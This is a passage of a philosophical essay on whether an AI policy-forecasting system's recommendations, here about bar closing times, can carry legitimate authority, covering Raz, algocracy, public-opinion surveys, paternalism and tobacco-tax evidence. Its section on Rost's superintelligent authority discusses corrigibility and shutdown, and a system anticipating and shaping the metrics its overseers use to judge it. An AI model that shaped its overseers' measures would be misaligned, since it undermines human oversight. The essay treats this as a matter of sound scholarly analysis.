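The parties may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could then use standards that people would accept in a hypothetical negotiation, or that each party could run its own system where this hardly affects outsiders. Neither reply helps much with closing times, which are the same for everyone in the region. Predicting a hypothetical agreement also gives power to whoever makes the prediction. If talks fail and nothing changes, group 1 stays at a life satisfaction of 4, so delay harms it more than any other group.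 The case for negotiation is therefore stronger for setting limits on a system than for choosing among the policies that remain.

### When voters reject what their own weight implies

Suppose the region holds a referendum on how much a point of life satisfaction should count for group 1, and the result is a weight of 1.2. The system calculates the totals:

- A: 25,200
- B: 20,000 × 1.2 = 24,000
- C: 12,000 × 1.2 + 14,000 = 28,400

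It picks C, and the weight is well within the range for which C comes first. But in a direct vote between A and C, residents who vote according to their own life satisfaction choose A by 80 to 20, so the public has rejected the policy that follows from the value it chose.

A defender of the system can say that residents voted in the referendum on what they owe one another, while the direct vote recorded what each would gain. Most of A's supporters would gain only 0.02 points each by choosing it over C, while each member of group 1 would lose 0.6. People often commit themselves to a principle because they expect to be tempted to abandon it later, and a weight that applied only when the majority benefited would protect nobody. C's lead is also larger than before, and the loss to each member of group 3 could rise from 0.20 points to nearly 0.36 before A overtook C.

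An opponent can reply that voters never agreed to the rest of the calculation. They chose a weight for group 1 but may not have agreed to count only life satisfaction. Some may object to early closing because it restricts adults, regardless of how it affects their survey answers. Others may have chosen 1.2 to express sympathy without knowing that it would close their local bar. If groups 2 and 3 had understood the arithmetic and voted selfishly, they would have chosen a weight below 0.93 to get A. The result of 1.2 could therefore reflect either real concern for group 1 or a failure to see the consequences.

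Voters can also reach this result without being selfish or confused. Suppose three councillors all want to maximise weighted life satisfaction:

| Councillor | Weight on group 1 | Would C help group 1 by 0.6 points? | Preferred programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1.2 | Yes | C |
| Evan | 1.2 | No, it would do nothing | A |
| Farah | 0.8 | Yes | A |

Two of the three support a weight of 1.2, and two believe that C would help. Combining those majorities leads to C, yet two of the three prefer A. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. Futarchy would replace the middle column with a market estimate, which would be an improvement if Evan is mistaken. The estimate would not change Farah's view of the weight, so she would still have grounds to oppose C.

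The division between ends and means also changes when people care about the means themselves. Hanson's design in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* lets the welfare measure include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. The region could subtract a penalty for restricting adults' choices. A penalty of about 0.03 points per resident would be enough to put A ahead of C, so whoever set it would in effect choose the programme.

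Representatives could go further and write a favourite project into the definition of welfare. Hanson's example is a large bonus for building a particular road, which traders would have to count. He suggests that courts could strike down such terms, and says that at worst futarchy would revert to something like ordinary democracy. But a judge would have to distinguish sincere values from disguised policies, and some terms, such as a penalty for early closing, could be either.

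The separation works best when people agree on the outcomes and care little about how the government achieves them. Choosing between two suppliers of the same vaccine may come close to meeting these conditions. Programme C is a hard case because it takes away something that people may value for its own sake.

The council could treat the system's first result as provisional. It would publish what a weight of 1.2 implies, including that members of group 2 would give up 0.02 points and members of group 3 would give up 0.5, and let residents reconsider the weight. It could also ask residents to compare A with an imaginary programme that has the same effects as C but restricts nobody. If most chose the imaginary programme, their objection to C would be the restriction, and the objective would have left out something they value. If most still chose A, the council would have reason to doubt that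 they meant 1.2.

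## Judging whether the result may bind people

If the council accepts the referendum's weight of 1.2, the system recommends programme C, and bars in the region have to close early. A bar owner who thinks the forecast is wrong can still expect a fine if she stays open. Whether she has a duty to close is a separate question. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify making one person's will subject to another's.

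The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes several senses of political authority. A government may be justified in issuing and enforcing orders, even if nobody has a duty to comply. It may have the power to create duties, as when a new speed limit makes it wrong to drive faster. It may also have a right to obedience, so that people who disobey have to answer to it. Programme C's good results are most directly relevant to whether enforcement is justified. Preventing harm may justify a passer-by in taking a drunk driver's keys, but it does not give the passer-by a right to the driver's obedience.

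### Raz's service conception

Raz holds that an authority earns its position by serving the people under it. His account, the service conception, makes three claims:

1. A directive should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive it.
2. The normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on those reasons by following her directives than by working out what to do yourself.
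3. A binding directive replaces the reasons it rests on, so you should not weigh them again.

Taxation shows how these claims fit together. People already have reason to contribute a fair share to public services, but few could work out how much that is. Tax law gives them a figure. Someone who then pays less because she thinks roads get too much money is counting that consideration twice, since parliament has already weighed it.

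A system that predicts outcomes well seems to fit this account. Some residents of group 1 keep drinking and gambling later than they mean to. They may do better by their own standards if they treat closing time as settled than if they decide each night when to stop.

But the test applies to each person separately, and programme C does not help everyone. If only their own life satisfaction matters, members of group 1 have good reason to comply, while members of group 3, and perhaps the bar workers in group 2, have none. Raz accepts this kind of result. He doubts that states have authority over all their people on every subject they claim to control.

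Moral reasons could extend the duty to group 3. Groups 1 and 3 are the same size, so under programme C each member of group 3 in effect gives up 0.2 points so that someone in group 1 can gain 0.6. If a member of group 3 already owes that much to people who are worse off, the closing time may help her do her duty. A forecast can supply both numbers, but it can't show that she owes anything. The weight of 1.2 records what voters decided she owes, and she may have voted against it.

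### What a good forecaster still lacks

On one reading of Raz, the bar owner must also have good grounds to believe that she would do better by following the system. On another, it is enough that she would do better, whether or not she can know it. The second reading is dangerous in politics, because anyone who wants to rule can claim to meet it.

Good grounds would normally come from a track record, which is slow to build for policies. Suppose the system picks the better of two programmes 70% of the time, and the council on its own does so 60% of the time. If their errors are unrelated and both judge the same n decisions, the standard error of the gap between them is

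√((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ n) = √(0.45 ÷ n)

For a gap of 0.1 to be twice this, n must be 180. A council that makes ten such decisions a year would need 18 years, and developers would have replaced the model many times by then. Residents would also have to find out which programme was better each time, even though the region had tried only one. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that a system could anticipate and shape the figures its overseers use to judge it if it were far more capable than they are.

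Raz also thinks that some decisions are better left to the person they affect, even if she will decide badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which government psychologists could direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would choose. Letting Alf choose his own friends may still matter more. Adults' choices about how to spend their evenings may deserve similar protection.

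Even a reliable system may not deserve complete deference. In an invented case, a resident would decide correctly in 70 of 100 situations on her own, while the system's directives are right in 80. Five of its 20 mistakes are obvious to her. If she obeys by habit but disobeys when a directive is obviously wrong, she gets 85 right, compared with 80 if she always obeys. The philosopher Travis Quigley argues that a habit of obedience that people can break is likely to produce better results than Raz's kind of deference. Raz allows people to disobey in clear cases, so the two views may differ little in practice. But if the reason to obey is that it produces good results, those results seem to justify only a habit that people can break.

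Knowing best would not give someone a right to rule, even if everyone agreed that they knew best. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring such a right from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. Stephen Darwall, also a philosopher, gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. The client may be foolish to ignore the advice, but she is not accountable to the adviser for ignoring it. Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow directives without owing that duty to whoever issues them.

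Thomas Christiano's example is harder to answer. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would run it less effectively than anyone else they could appoint. Doing the job is his best way of slowing production, so Raz's test implies that the Nazis have authority over him. To repair the test, Nathan Adams has proposed requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise its responsibility for the power it holds. A forecasting system might be trustworthy, but it is unclear what it would mean for software to recognise responsibility.

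### How a council can have authority when it is wrong

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) sets three standards for power exercised through algorithms. It must aim at justified ends, follow legitimate procedures, and be held by people with the authority to use it. Programme C's high score helps with only the first.

Consent might give the council the authority that the score can't. But the bar owner never agreed to obey the council, and it is hard to treat her staying in the region as agreement. David Hume compared people in her position to a man carried onto a ship without his consent, who can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into the sea.

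Other philosophers argue that some goals, such as public order, are so urgent that everyone must support the institutions needed to achieve them. This argument is strongest where people have to coordinate. If one bar stays open late, it may draw customers from all the others and defeat the purpose of the limit. A. John Simmons objects that people can often serve the same goal in another way. For example, the bar owner might prefer to pay for a gambling clinic.

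Christiano bases an institution's authority on whether it treats people as equals in ways they can recognise. An elected council may do this if it gives the bar owner a vote, a hearing and a right of appeal. She could then have a duty to comply even if the council has misjudged programme C. Philosophers call such a duty content-independent because it comes from who made the rule and how, not from the rule's merits. A forecast can't create such a duty, because if it turns out to be wrong, it no longer gives her any reason to close.

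The score is therefore one of the council's reasons for passing a rule, and the duty to obey comes from the council's decision. German constitutional law works similarly, as *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) explains. A statute must explicitly permit any interference with freedom or property, and the officials involved must be appointed through a chain of decisions that leads back to parliament. Private bodies may exercise public powers only with a special justification, such as superior expertise. A council that approved every recommendation unread would formally preserve the chain of decisions but give up the judgment that voters elected it to exercise.

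### The dispute over rule by algorithm

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher argued that algocracy, or rule by algorithm, threatens legitimacy because people cannot properly take part in decisions they don't understand. The bar owner can ask a councillor why closing time is midnight, but she would learn little from examining the millions of numbers inside a model.

Wisconsin's supreme court faced a mild version of this problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although the developer kept its method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and held that judges could consider its estimate but not let it determine the sentence. Rost points out that COMPAS is a simple statistical model, which people could follow if the company published it. Better tools or disclosure rules can fix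 that kind of opacity, but they would not help if people could not understand the reasoning even if they could see every step.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) replies to Danaher that opacity does not by itself make a government illegitimate, but does when it leads rulers to violate the public's rights or their own obligations to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that opponents of algocracy need a new argument. One may be that the officials who adopt an algorithm still have these obligations. A council that follows an algorithm's recommendation to close a bar owes the owner an explanation, which it can't give if it doesn't understand the recommendation.

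The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra defended a technocracy of AI in 2020. He considered five objections: that people need political activity to live well, that government is legitimate only if people participate in it, that machines are not moral beings, that such a government would lack transparency, and that it would lack accountability. He thought none of these was decisive if people still set society's basic goals and had working controls and backups. A defender can add that most citizens take little part in politics today and hardly anyone understands a whole national budget.

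Sætra's conditions are difficult to meet. In Programme C, many people care about the restriction itself, so it is hard to leave only the goals to the public. The public can also lose control gradually. Rost describes legislatures that hand over one more subject after each success, and crises in which a system exceeds its mandate and wins approval afterwards. Boundaries between subjects are vague, so responsibility for public health could justify managing housing and transport too. Even if every extension were democratic, the public could end up controlling very little.

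Epistocracy, or rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly, usually means giving more power to well-informed citizens. Critics object that these citizens tend to be richer and better educated and may neglect everyone else. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025) argues that the most popular objections do not apply to rule by an AI that decides better than any person or group. For example, an AI belongs to no social class, though it may learn one class's priorities from its training data.

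Donahue rejects AI rule for a different reason: it would give a people too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together. Individuals could still be generous or brave, but if the region helped its unhappiest residents only because an AI had ordered it to, the public could take little credit for that help.

If residents used this opportunity to debate the matter and chose programme A, group 1 would miss out on 12,000 WELLBYs a year that it would have gained from C. Its members could fairly ask why they should lose so much for the sake of their neighbours' moral record. Donahue's argument is a persuasive reason to leave people some important decisions that they might get wrong, but it is less persuasive where mistakes would mainly harm a minority who voted the other way.

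In 2025, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three ways of giving an AI system values: collecting moral judgments from a crowd, training the system on people's ratings of its answers, and training it to follow written principles. They argued that none of these gives people a good reason to accept the system's answer to a moral question on which reasonable people disagree. For example, if most raters would close bars at midnight, that doesn't show that a bar owner who disagrees is mistaken, and she never authorised the raters to decide for her.

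The answer can also depend on which model a government buys. Engel reports a test of four language models on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. All four were more willing than human participants to divert a runaway trolley towards one person. Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to push someone off a bridge or sacrifice a patient who would otherwise survive, while the other three readily chose to do so.

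Elections face part of the same objection, because losing a vote doesn't show that a person was wrong either. But the loser has a political reason to accept the result, because she had an equal say in a procedure that settles a question on which everyone needs a single answer. The same reason could apply to a system's results if the public voted on its welfare weights, and both futarchy and Democratic AI include a vote of some kind. The authority would then come from the vote, not from the system's training.

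### Rost's conditions for a superintelligent authority

These arguments become more pressing if a system is far more capable than anyone who might check it. Rost considers a superintelligence with binding but limited powers, and defines the arrangement by five conditions:

1. The system far exceeds every person and institution across a wide range of the abilities that government needs, and it has a defined role within several levels of government.
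2. A constitution limits it to a specified task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty.
3. National, regional and local governments keep full authority over everything they have not explicitly delegated.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
5. Its mandate needs regular renewal.

Meeting these conditions would not make the arrangement legitimate. Rost then applies six tests that an acceptable arrangement must pass, and compares the system with existing institutions.

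| Test | Question | Existing case | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Sentencing software | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone demand answers and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
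| Non-domination | Can people prevent it from interfering at will? | European Commission | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Can government cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

Rost assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate, so these failures can occur even if it has no hostile goals. The main problem is that several checks rely on people being able to judge the system's work. A central bank may be secretive and still have to answer to parliament, which can replace its governor. These checks work because legislators and their economists can judge whether inflation is on target. If nobody can judge a system's work, citizens can't assess its reasons, hold it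 to account or contest its decisions.

One objection is that Rost chose tests from democratic theory that a superintelligence was bound to fail. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results, so not everything fails them. This shows that human institutions can pass the tests, but not that the tests are right for a machine. Someone who cares only about outcomes could drop the requirement that citizens understand the reasons, but would still need a way to measure outcomes independently of the system. A large enough gap in ability between people and the system would threaten that too. Rost's case also involves a single system, and several systems that checked one another might do better on resilience and non-domination.

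The region's system is nowhere near this case. Anyone can redo the arithmetic that put programme C first. The bar owner can't easily check whether programme C adds 0.6 points for group 1, but she could hire a statistician to examine the estimate. Before giving a more capable model the job, the council could ask whether an outside expert could still find its mistakes.

### Whether citizens accept AI in policymaking

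Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three kinds, a division that comes largely from debates about the European Union. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens can influence a decision, throughput legitimacy on whether the procedure is fair, open and accountable, and output legitimacy on whether the decision solves the problem. In the region, the referendum provides input legitimacy, published calculations contribute to throughput legitimacy, and higher life satisfaction would provide output legitimacy.

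Surveys can measure only whether people see an authority as legitimate, which Engel distinguishes from the kind of legitimacy that creates a duty to obey. Governments also have practical reasons to care about how people see them. Engel cites research showing that people comply with the law largely because of how officials and courts have treated them or those close to them.

In April 2019, Lünich and Starke ran an experiment on the EU budget with 572 members of a German volunteer panel. Participants read that politicians set the budget, that AI set it alone, or that AI made proposals which politicians then passed. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) tested perceptions of a decision about where to build wind turbines, in which either an AI or a citizens' council proposed sites and officials made the final decision. That study was run in the summer of 2022 with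 1,205 Germans, using quotas for age, gender and education.

The table shows how many points higher or lower each arrangement with AI scored than the arrangement without AI, on five-point scales. An asterisk marks differences too small to distinguish from zero.

| Measure | EU budget: AI alone | EU budget: AI and politicians | Wind turbines: AI and officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
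| Throughput legitimacy | −0.35 | −0.07* | −0.01* |
| Output: reaches its goals | −0.22 | −0.08* | +0.01* |
| Output: approval of the decision | −0.35 | +0.03* | −0.06* |

On every measure, people objected to AI deciding alone. When humans had the last word, people mainly felt that citizens had less influence. Participants in the budget study were told only that the AI used all available data to deliver optimal results, not what it was trying to maximise, so the study provides little evidence of how people would react to an objective they had voted for.

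In the wind study, the human arrangement included a citizens' council, while the AI used data about local opinion, so the gap of 0.23 may reflect the missing council rather than the use of AI. Lünich and colleagues suggest that the gap might shrink if the AI were compared with an ordinary planning procedure. They also told half of the participants that energy was a matter of national security, which made no detectable difference.

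Participants' views of wind power mattered much more than the role of AI. Each additional point of support for wind power was associated with 0.88 points more approval of the decision. An experiment that Engel describes suggests why participation and results are hard to separate. People earned money, paid 30% of it in tax, and could pay extra to influence which charity received the tax. They paid more for greater influence, but most believed, correctly, that other people would choose charities they liked. They therefore seem to have valued influence largely as a way of getting the result they wanted.

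Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 Britons short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Compared with descriptions of human officials, descriptions of AI that stressed its benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. They also raised people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

Other participants read about the same benefits plus one of three risks: that government would become dependent on AI, that people could not challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Trust fell below the level for human officials. The average sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, and between 66% and 71% of participants wanted less AI in government. Participants gave these reactions within minutes of reading a prepared text, whereas a real debate would include replies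 to the arguments. Still, Wuttke and colleagues have reason to warn that early success could give way to distrust as people learn more about the risks.

In general surveys, too, people support AI that assists decision-makers more than AI that replaces them. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan about AI in parliament. In both countries, people were more willing to let AI help members of parliament than decide in their place, and Britons were especially opposed to handing over decisions. People who trusted their government tended to be more accepting of AI in parliament, while those who feared AI tended to be less so.

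Public support for AI in politics can vary widely with the wording of the question. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions. Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) cites a 2021 poll in which most Europeans wanted AI to replace at least some of their politicians. Support for replacing politicians may reflect a low opinion of them more than confidence in AI.

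A government might also increase acceptance of a decision without changing it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display shows those experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display made decisions seem more legitimate, even though every participant saw decisions that went against their preferences.

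The council could show the bar owner what gamblers' families have been through. This would be worth doing, because she would understand her neighbours better and might accept the closing time more readily. But it would not change whether she has a duty to close, because a council that had cancelled its elections could gain her acceptance in the same way.

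## Deciding when the figures may override people's own choices

A council may have the right to set closing times and still need a good reason to use it. Part of programme C's score comes from residents who drink and gamble less because the bars and betting shops have shut. A council that counts those points is restricting adults partly for their own good, which is paternalism.

Outcome statistics make paternalism tempting. Suppose a survey shows that residents who gamble after midnight average 5 for life satisfaction, while everyone else averages 6.7. An official who wants to raise the average will look for ways to stop late gambling. Some of the gap is probably confounding, because unhappy people may gamble more. But even a perfect trial could show only that people became more satisfied once they couldn't gamble, not whether they would have agreed to give up gambling in exchange for that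 satisfaction. People often choose things that lower their scores, such as nursing a dying parent, and would choose them again, but the data don't distinguish these people from compulsive gamblers.

### Three reasons for restricting a choice

The council could have three reasons for closing bars early. Late drinkers may harm other people by waking them or starting fights. They may be making a mistake by their own standards, like a gambler who means to stop after losing £20 but loses £200. Or the council may think a quiet evening is a better way to live. Outcome statistics can support the first reason directly. The second also requires evidence of what the drinkers wanted, and no statistic can establish the third.

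The last two are easy to confuse. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) starts from a presumption in favour of people's own choices, which missing information or a bias can defeat. But he notes that what looks like a mistake may be a disagreement about what makes a life go well.

John Stuart Mill accepted only the first reason. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use force against adults only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. He thought adults know their own circumstances and feelings far better than officials, who have to judge by general rules. He also thought that people develop their judgment by using it, and that society learns from their "experiments in living". He did allow a passer-by to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

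Mill accepted licences for pubs, closing hours that helped the police keep order, and the loss of a licence after repeated disturbances. He rejected limits meant to make drink harder to get, which he said treated workers like children. He could therefore have supported programme C as a measure against disorder, but not as a way to make drinkers more satisfied.

### Steering people without forbidding anything

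In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler propose a milder form of paternalism. They argue that people's preferences are often ill-formed and depend on defaults and on how the options are presented. Since whoever designs a form or a menu will influence people anyway, they think designers should steer people towards what is good for them and leave every option open. They call this a nudge. By their definition, quoted in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016), a nudge forbids nothing, leaves economic incentives largely unchanged, and is easy and cheap to avoid. A weekly limit in a betting app would qualify if customers could change it in seconds, but Programme C does not, because nobody can opt out of a bar's closure.

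Every form needs some default, but a designer could choose the one that most people would pick for themselves, without judging what is good for them.

AI could steer each person differently. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, describes "choice engines", which ask people about their situation and preferences and then recommend options. A car buyer might learn that paying $800 more now would save her $8,000 in fuel over ten years. The engine could list suitable cars, or it could make her click through warnings before she chose a wasteful one. A highly paternalistic engine would block that choice. Sunstein is mainly concerned with internalities, the economists' term for harm that people do to their future selves.

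A choice engine in the region could ask a resident how she wants to spend her evenings and propose a limit for her alone, so someone in group 3 who enjoys a late drink would lose nothing. But a gambling company could build an engine that exploited the same weaknesses. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) warns about self-interested designers and calls for legal safeguards against manipulation.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that a choice engine is most dangerous when it works well. Mill's case for leaving people free to choose rests partly on the claim that they know their own interests best, and a good enough engine would make that claim false. His argument that people develop judgment by choosing would still hold, because a person who always accepts the top recommendation gets no practice. Better knowledge of people's interests also doesn't settle who should decide, since, as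 Raz recognised, some decisions are better left to the person they affect.

### Experts, true preferences and averages

Planners make mistakes too. Liscow and Markovits note that economic experts are deeply unrepresentative of the public in their backgrounds and policy views. This matters more when experts correct people's choices than when they help people get what they want, because they have to judge what counts as a mistake. Liscow and Markovits find that experts often make this judgment on unstated grounds. Using AI doesn't remove the problem, because choice engines may share human biases or have new ones, as Sunstein accepts.

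The economist Robert Sugden objects that libertarian paternalists have never explained how to find the "true" preferences they want to serve. A resident might plan at six in the evening to be home by eleven. At eleven she wants to stay out, the next morning she regrets staying, and at age seventy she is glad of her late nights. An official who treats the six o'clock plan as her real preference has made a value judgement. Sunstein openly makes such a judgement when he assumes that a rational person adds up her wellbeing over her whole life.

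A policy can also improve behaviour on average and still help the wrong people. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels affect people with good self-control more than those who struggle with it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have a similar pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. Some members of Group 1 could likewise end up worse off under programme C, even though the group gains on average.

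Sunstein (2026) bases a rough guide on these differences in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*. Bans are easiest to defend on welfare grounds when all or most people are making a mistake. Nudges often work better when people differ. If people differ but know the facts and have no relevant bias, the government has good reason to leave them alone.

### Do tobacco taxes make smokers happier?

Smoking is a good test of whether a government can improve people's lives by discouraging something they choose to do. Two economic theories predict that people will smoke less when taxes rise, but they differ on whether smokers end up better off. In the theory of rational addiction, smokers have already weighed the pleasure against the harm, so a tax only makes them worse off. In the other theory, smokers give too much weight to the present and keep breaking their plans to quit, so a tax can make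 them better off by helping them keep those plans.

Suppose quitting costs a smoker 3 units of discomfort this year and brings 5 units of benefit next year, and she counts everything after the current year at half its value. Quitting next year looks worthwhile:

(5 − 3) ÷ 2 = +1

Quitting now does not:

−3 + 5 ÷ 2 = −0.5

The next year, she makes the same calculation and puts off quitting again. If she knows that she will otherwise never quit, a tax that adds more than 0.5 units to her cost of smoking this year is enough to make her stop. The tax has helped her, judged by her earlier plan.

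Since the theories predict the same behaviour, Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, looked at reported happiness instead. They used surveys from the United States and Canada to compare people who were likely to smoke with people who weren't, as states and provinces changed their taxes at different times. They studied likely smokers rather than actual smokers because a tax changes who smokes. Each extra cent of tax reduced the proportion of likely smokers who were unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 in Canada, relative to other people. At that rate, a 50-cent American tax would reduce unhappiness among likely smokers by as much as moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top.

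By Gruber and Mullainathan's figures, a 10-cent rise in the cigarette tax would reduce smoking in the United States by about 6% but unhappiness among likely smokers by roughly 10%. The fall in unhappiness seems too large compared with the fall in smoking.

Later studies found a smaller effect or the opposite one. Leicester and Levell (2016), in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being*, followed the same British people from 1991 to 2008. Relative to non-smokers, a tax rise of £1 a pack raised smokers' wellbeing by about 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 36, which is under 3% of a standard deviation. Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, point out that this gain is only relative. Non-smokers' scores seemed to fall as taxes rose, so smokers may have become less satisfied too.

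Odermatt and Stutzer used answers from 629,930 people in 40 European countries and regions. They estimate that a 50% rise in cigarette prices lowers the life satisfaction of someone certain to smoke by 0.09 points on a four-point scale. Higher prices didn't help people who had tried and failed to quit, but smoking bans seemed to raise satisfaction by about 0.09 points among those most likely to have done so. That estimate fell to about 0.05 and was no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers allowed each group its own trend over time.

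| Study | Higher taxes or prices | Smoking bans |
|---|---|---|
| Gruber and Mullainathan, US and Canada | Likely smokers less often unhappy | Not tested |
| Leicester and Levell, Britain | Smokers slightly better off relative to non-smokers | No detectable effect |
| Odermatt and Stutzer, Europe | Likely smokers less satisfied | Failed quitters probably more satisfied |

Odermatt and Stutzer suggest that Gruber and Mullainathan may have credited taxes with the effects of smoking bans introduced around the same time. But their own results hardly changed when they left bans out, and they found no obvious explanation for the disagreement. Smoking may carry more stigma in North America, so people there gain more from giving it up. But *Do Cigarette Taxes and Smoke-Free Air Laws Affect Subjective Well-Being?* reports preliminary results from 2005 to 2010 in which American smokers who faced higher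 taxes were less satisfied, which greater stigma would not explain.

A tax also affects people who keep smoking differently from those who quit. The Cato Institute's *Cigarette Taxes and the Household Budget*, a summary of a 2025 study, reports that a $1 tax rise reduced the share of American households buying cigarettes by about one percentage point. Households that kept buying them spent $33 more on cigarettes over three months. Those with below-median incomes cut their combined spending on housing, clothing, education and health care by about $48.

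A system that learned from the first study would raise tobacco taxes for smokers' own good, but one that learned from the European study would not. Researchers still disagree on the direction of the effect after decades of tax changes, so the region should be cautious about any estimate that early closing makes drinkers more satisfied.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Ranking outcomes can conflict with letting people make their own choices, and better estimates would not remove that conflict. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no method of ranking social states can meet two modest demands for every possible set of individual preferences. The first is that if everyone prefers one state to another, it ranks higher. The second is that at least two people each have one private matter on which their own preference determines the ranking.

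*The Liberal Paradox* (Futility Closet, 2020) retells Sen's example of two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a racy novel. Prude would hate to read it, but would hate even more for Lewd to enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would find it more amusing if Prude had to.

| Person | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
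| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, and that choice is Lewd's business, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Prude would rather have nobody read the book than read it, and that choice is Prude's business, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". Together, these rankings make it better for Lewd to read the book than for Prude to, even though both of them prefer that Prude reads it.

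The trouble arises because a system that ranks whole social states counts people's preferences about other people's private lives. A total in WELLBYs always ranks a state higher if everyone is more satisfied in it, so private choice has to give way. Some members of group 2 may gain from programme C only because they like knowing that their neighbours are home by midnight. If such feelings account for more than about 0.013 of group 2's 0.3 points, C would not lead A without them.

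Analysts could try to remove these feelings from the total, but they can't tell from a score between 0 and 10 what caused it. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested letting people exercise their rights first and then ranking only the options that remain. For the region, that would mean a list of decisions that the system may not interfere with, even if doing so would raise the score. The council would still have to write the list. It would probably include what a resident drinks at home, but closing times are a harder case because they also affect the neighbours.

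### Programme C without the unchosen gains

Programme C produces 26,000 WELLBYs and A produces 25,200. If more than 800 of C's WELLBYs, about 3% of its total, come from stopping people doing what they chose for themselves, A ranks first once those are left out. That threshold equals 0.04 of the 0.6 points that each member of group 1 gains (20,000 × 0.04 = 800). With the referendum's weight of 1.2 on group 1, the threshold rises to about 0.13 points per member.

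To apply the rule, the council has to know where C's points come from. Suppose a study divided them as follows.

| Source | WELLBYs |
|---|---|
| Less noise, violence and debt caused by other people | +21,000 |
| People who drink or gamble less, and had wanted to | +6,500 |
| People who drink or gamble less, and had not wanted to | +2,500 |
| People who lose evenings they enjoyed | −4,000 |
| Total | 26,000 |

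The winner then depends on what the council leaves out. Programme A keeps all its points, because nobody has to take the bus.

| What the council counts for programme C | C's total | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 26,000 | C |
| Everything except unwanted gains | 23,500 | A |
| Effects caused by other people, and the lost evenings | 17,000 | A |
| Everything except unwanted gains and lost evenings | 27,500 | C |

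The rule in the last row would let the council take away people's evenings without counting what they lose, though it may look like the fairest because it treats gains and losses alike. Under Mill's principle, which is deliberately asymmetric, a person's loss is a reason not to restrict her even though her own good is not a reason to do so.

American regulators have faced the same question on a much larger scale. Under President Obama, the Department of Transportation estimated that fuel economy standards would bring benefits of $633 billion over fifteen years. Sunstein notes that $529 billion of this, or 84%, was money that car buyers would save on fuel. On the standard economic view, these savings may not count as benefits, because buyers could have chosen efficient cars and may have preferred faster or larger ones. Sunstein replies that buyers may overlook fuel costs, and cites a study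 in which they valued a dollar of future fuel savings at only 16 to 39 cents. Other research has questioned whether buyers overlook these costs. By contrast, Weinhold and Chaloupka report that the Food and Drug Administration counted the wellbeing that ex-smokers might lose as a cost of tobacco rules.

There are good practical reasons to leave the unwanted gains out. The tobacco studies suggest that they are among the hardest effects to estimate. Counting them would also give a government a reason to restrict any activity whose participants report low scores. Cato Unbound warns that small steps add up, noting that banning smoking on planes once seemed moderate and some cities now go much further. But smoke also harms other people, which weakens this example. Life satisfaction scores may also understate what people lose, because residents who get used to staying in could return to their old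 scores even if they would still rather go out.

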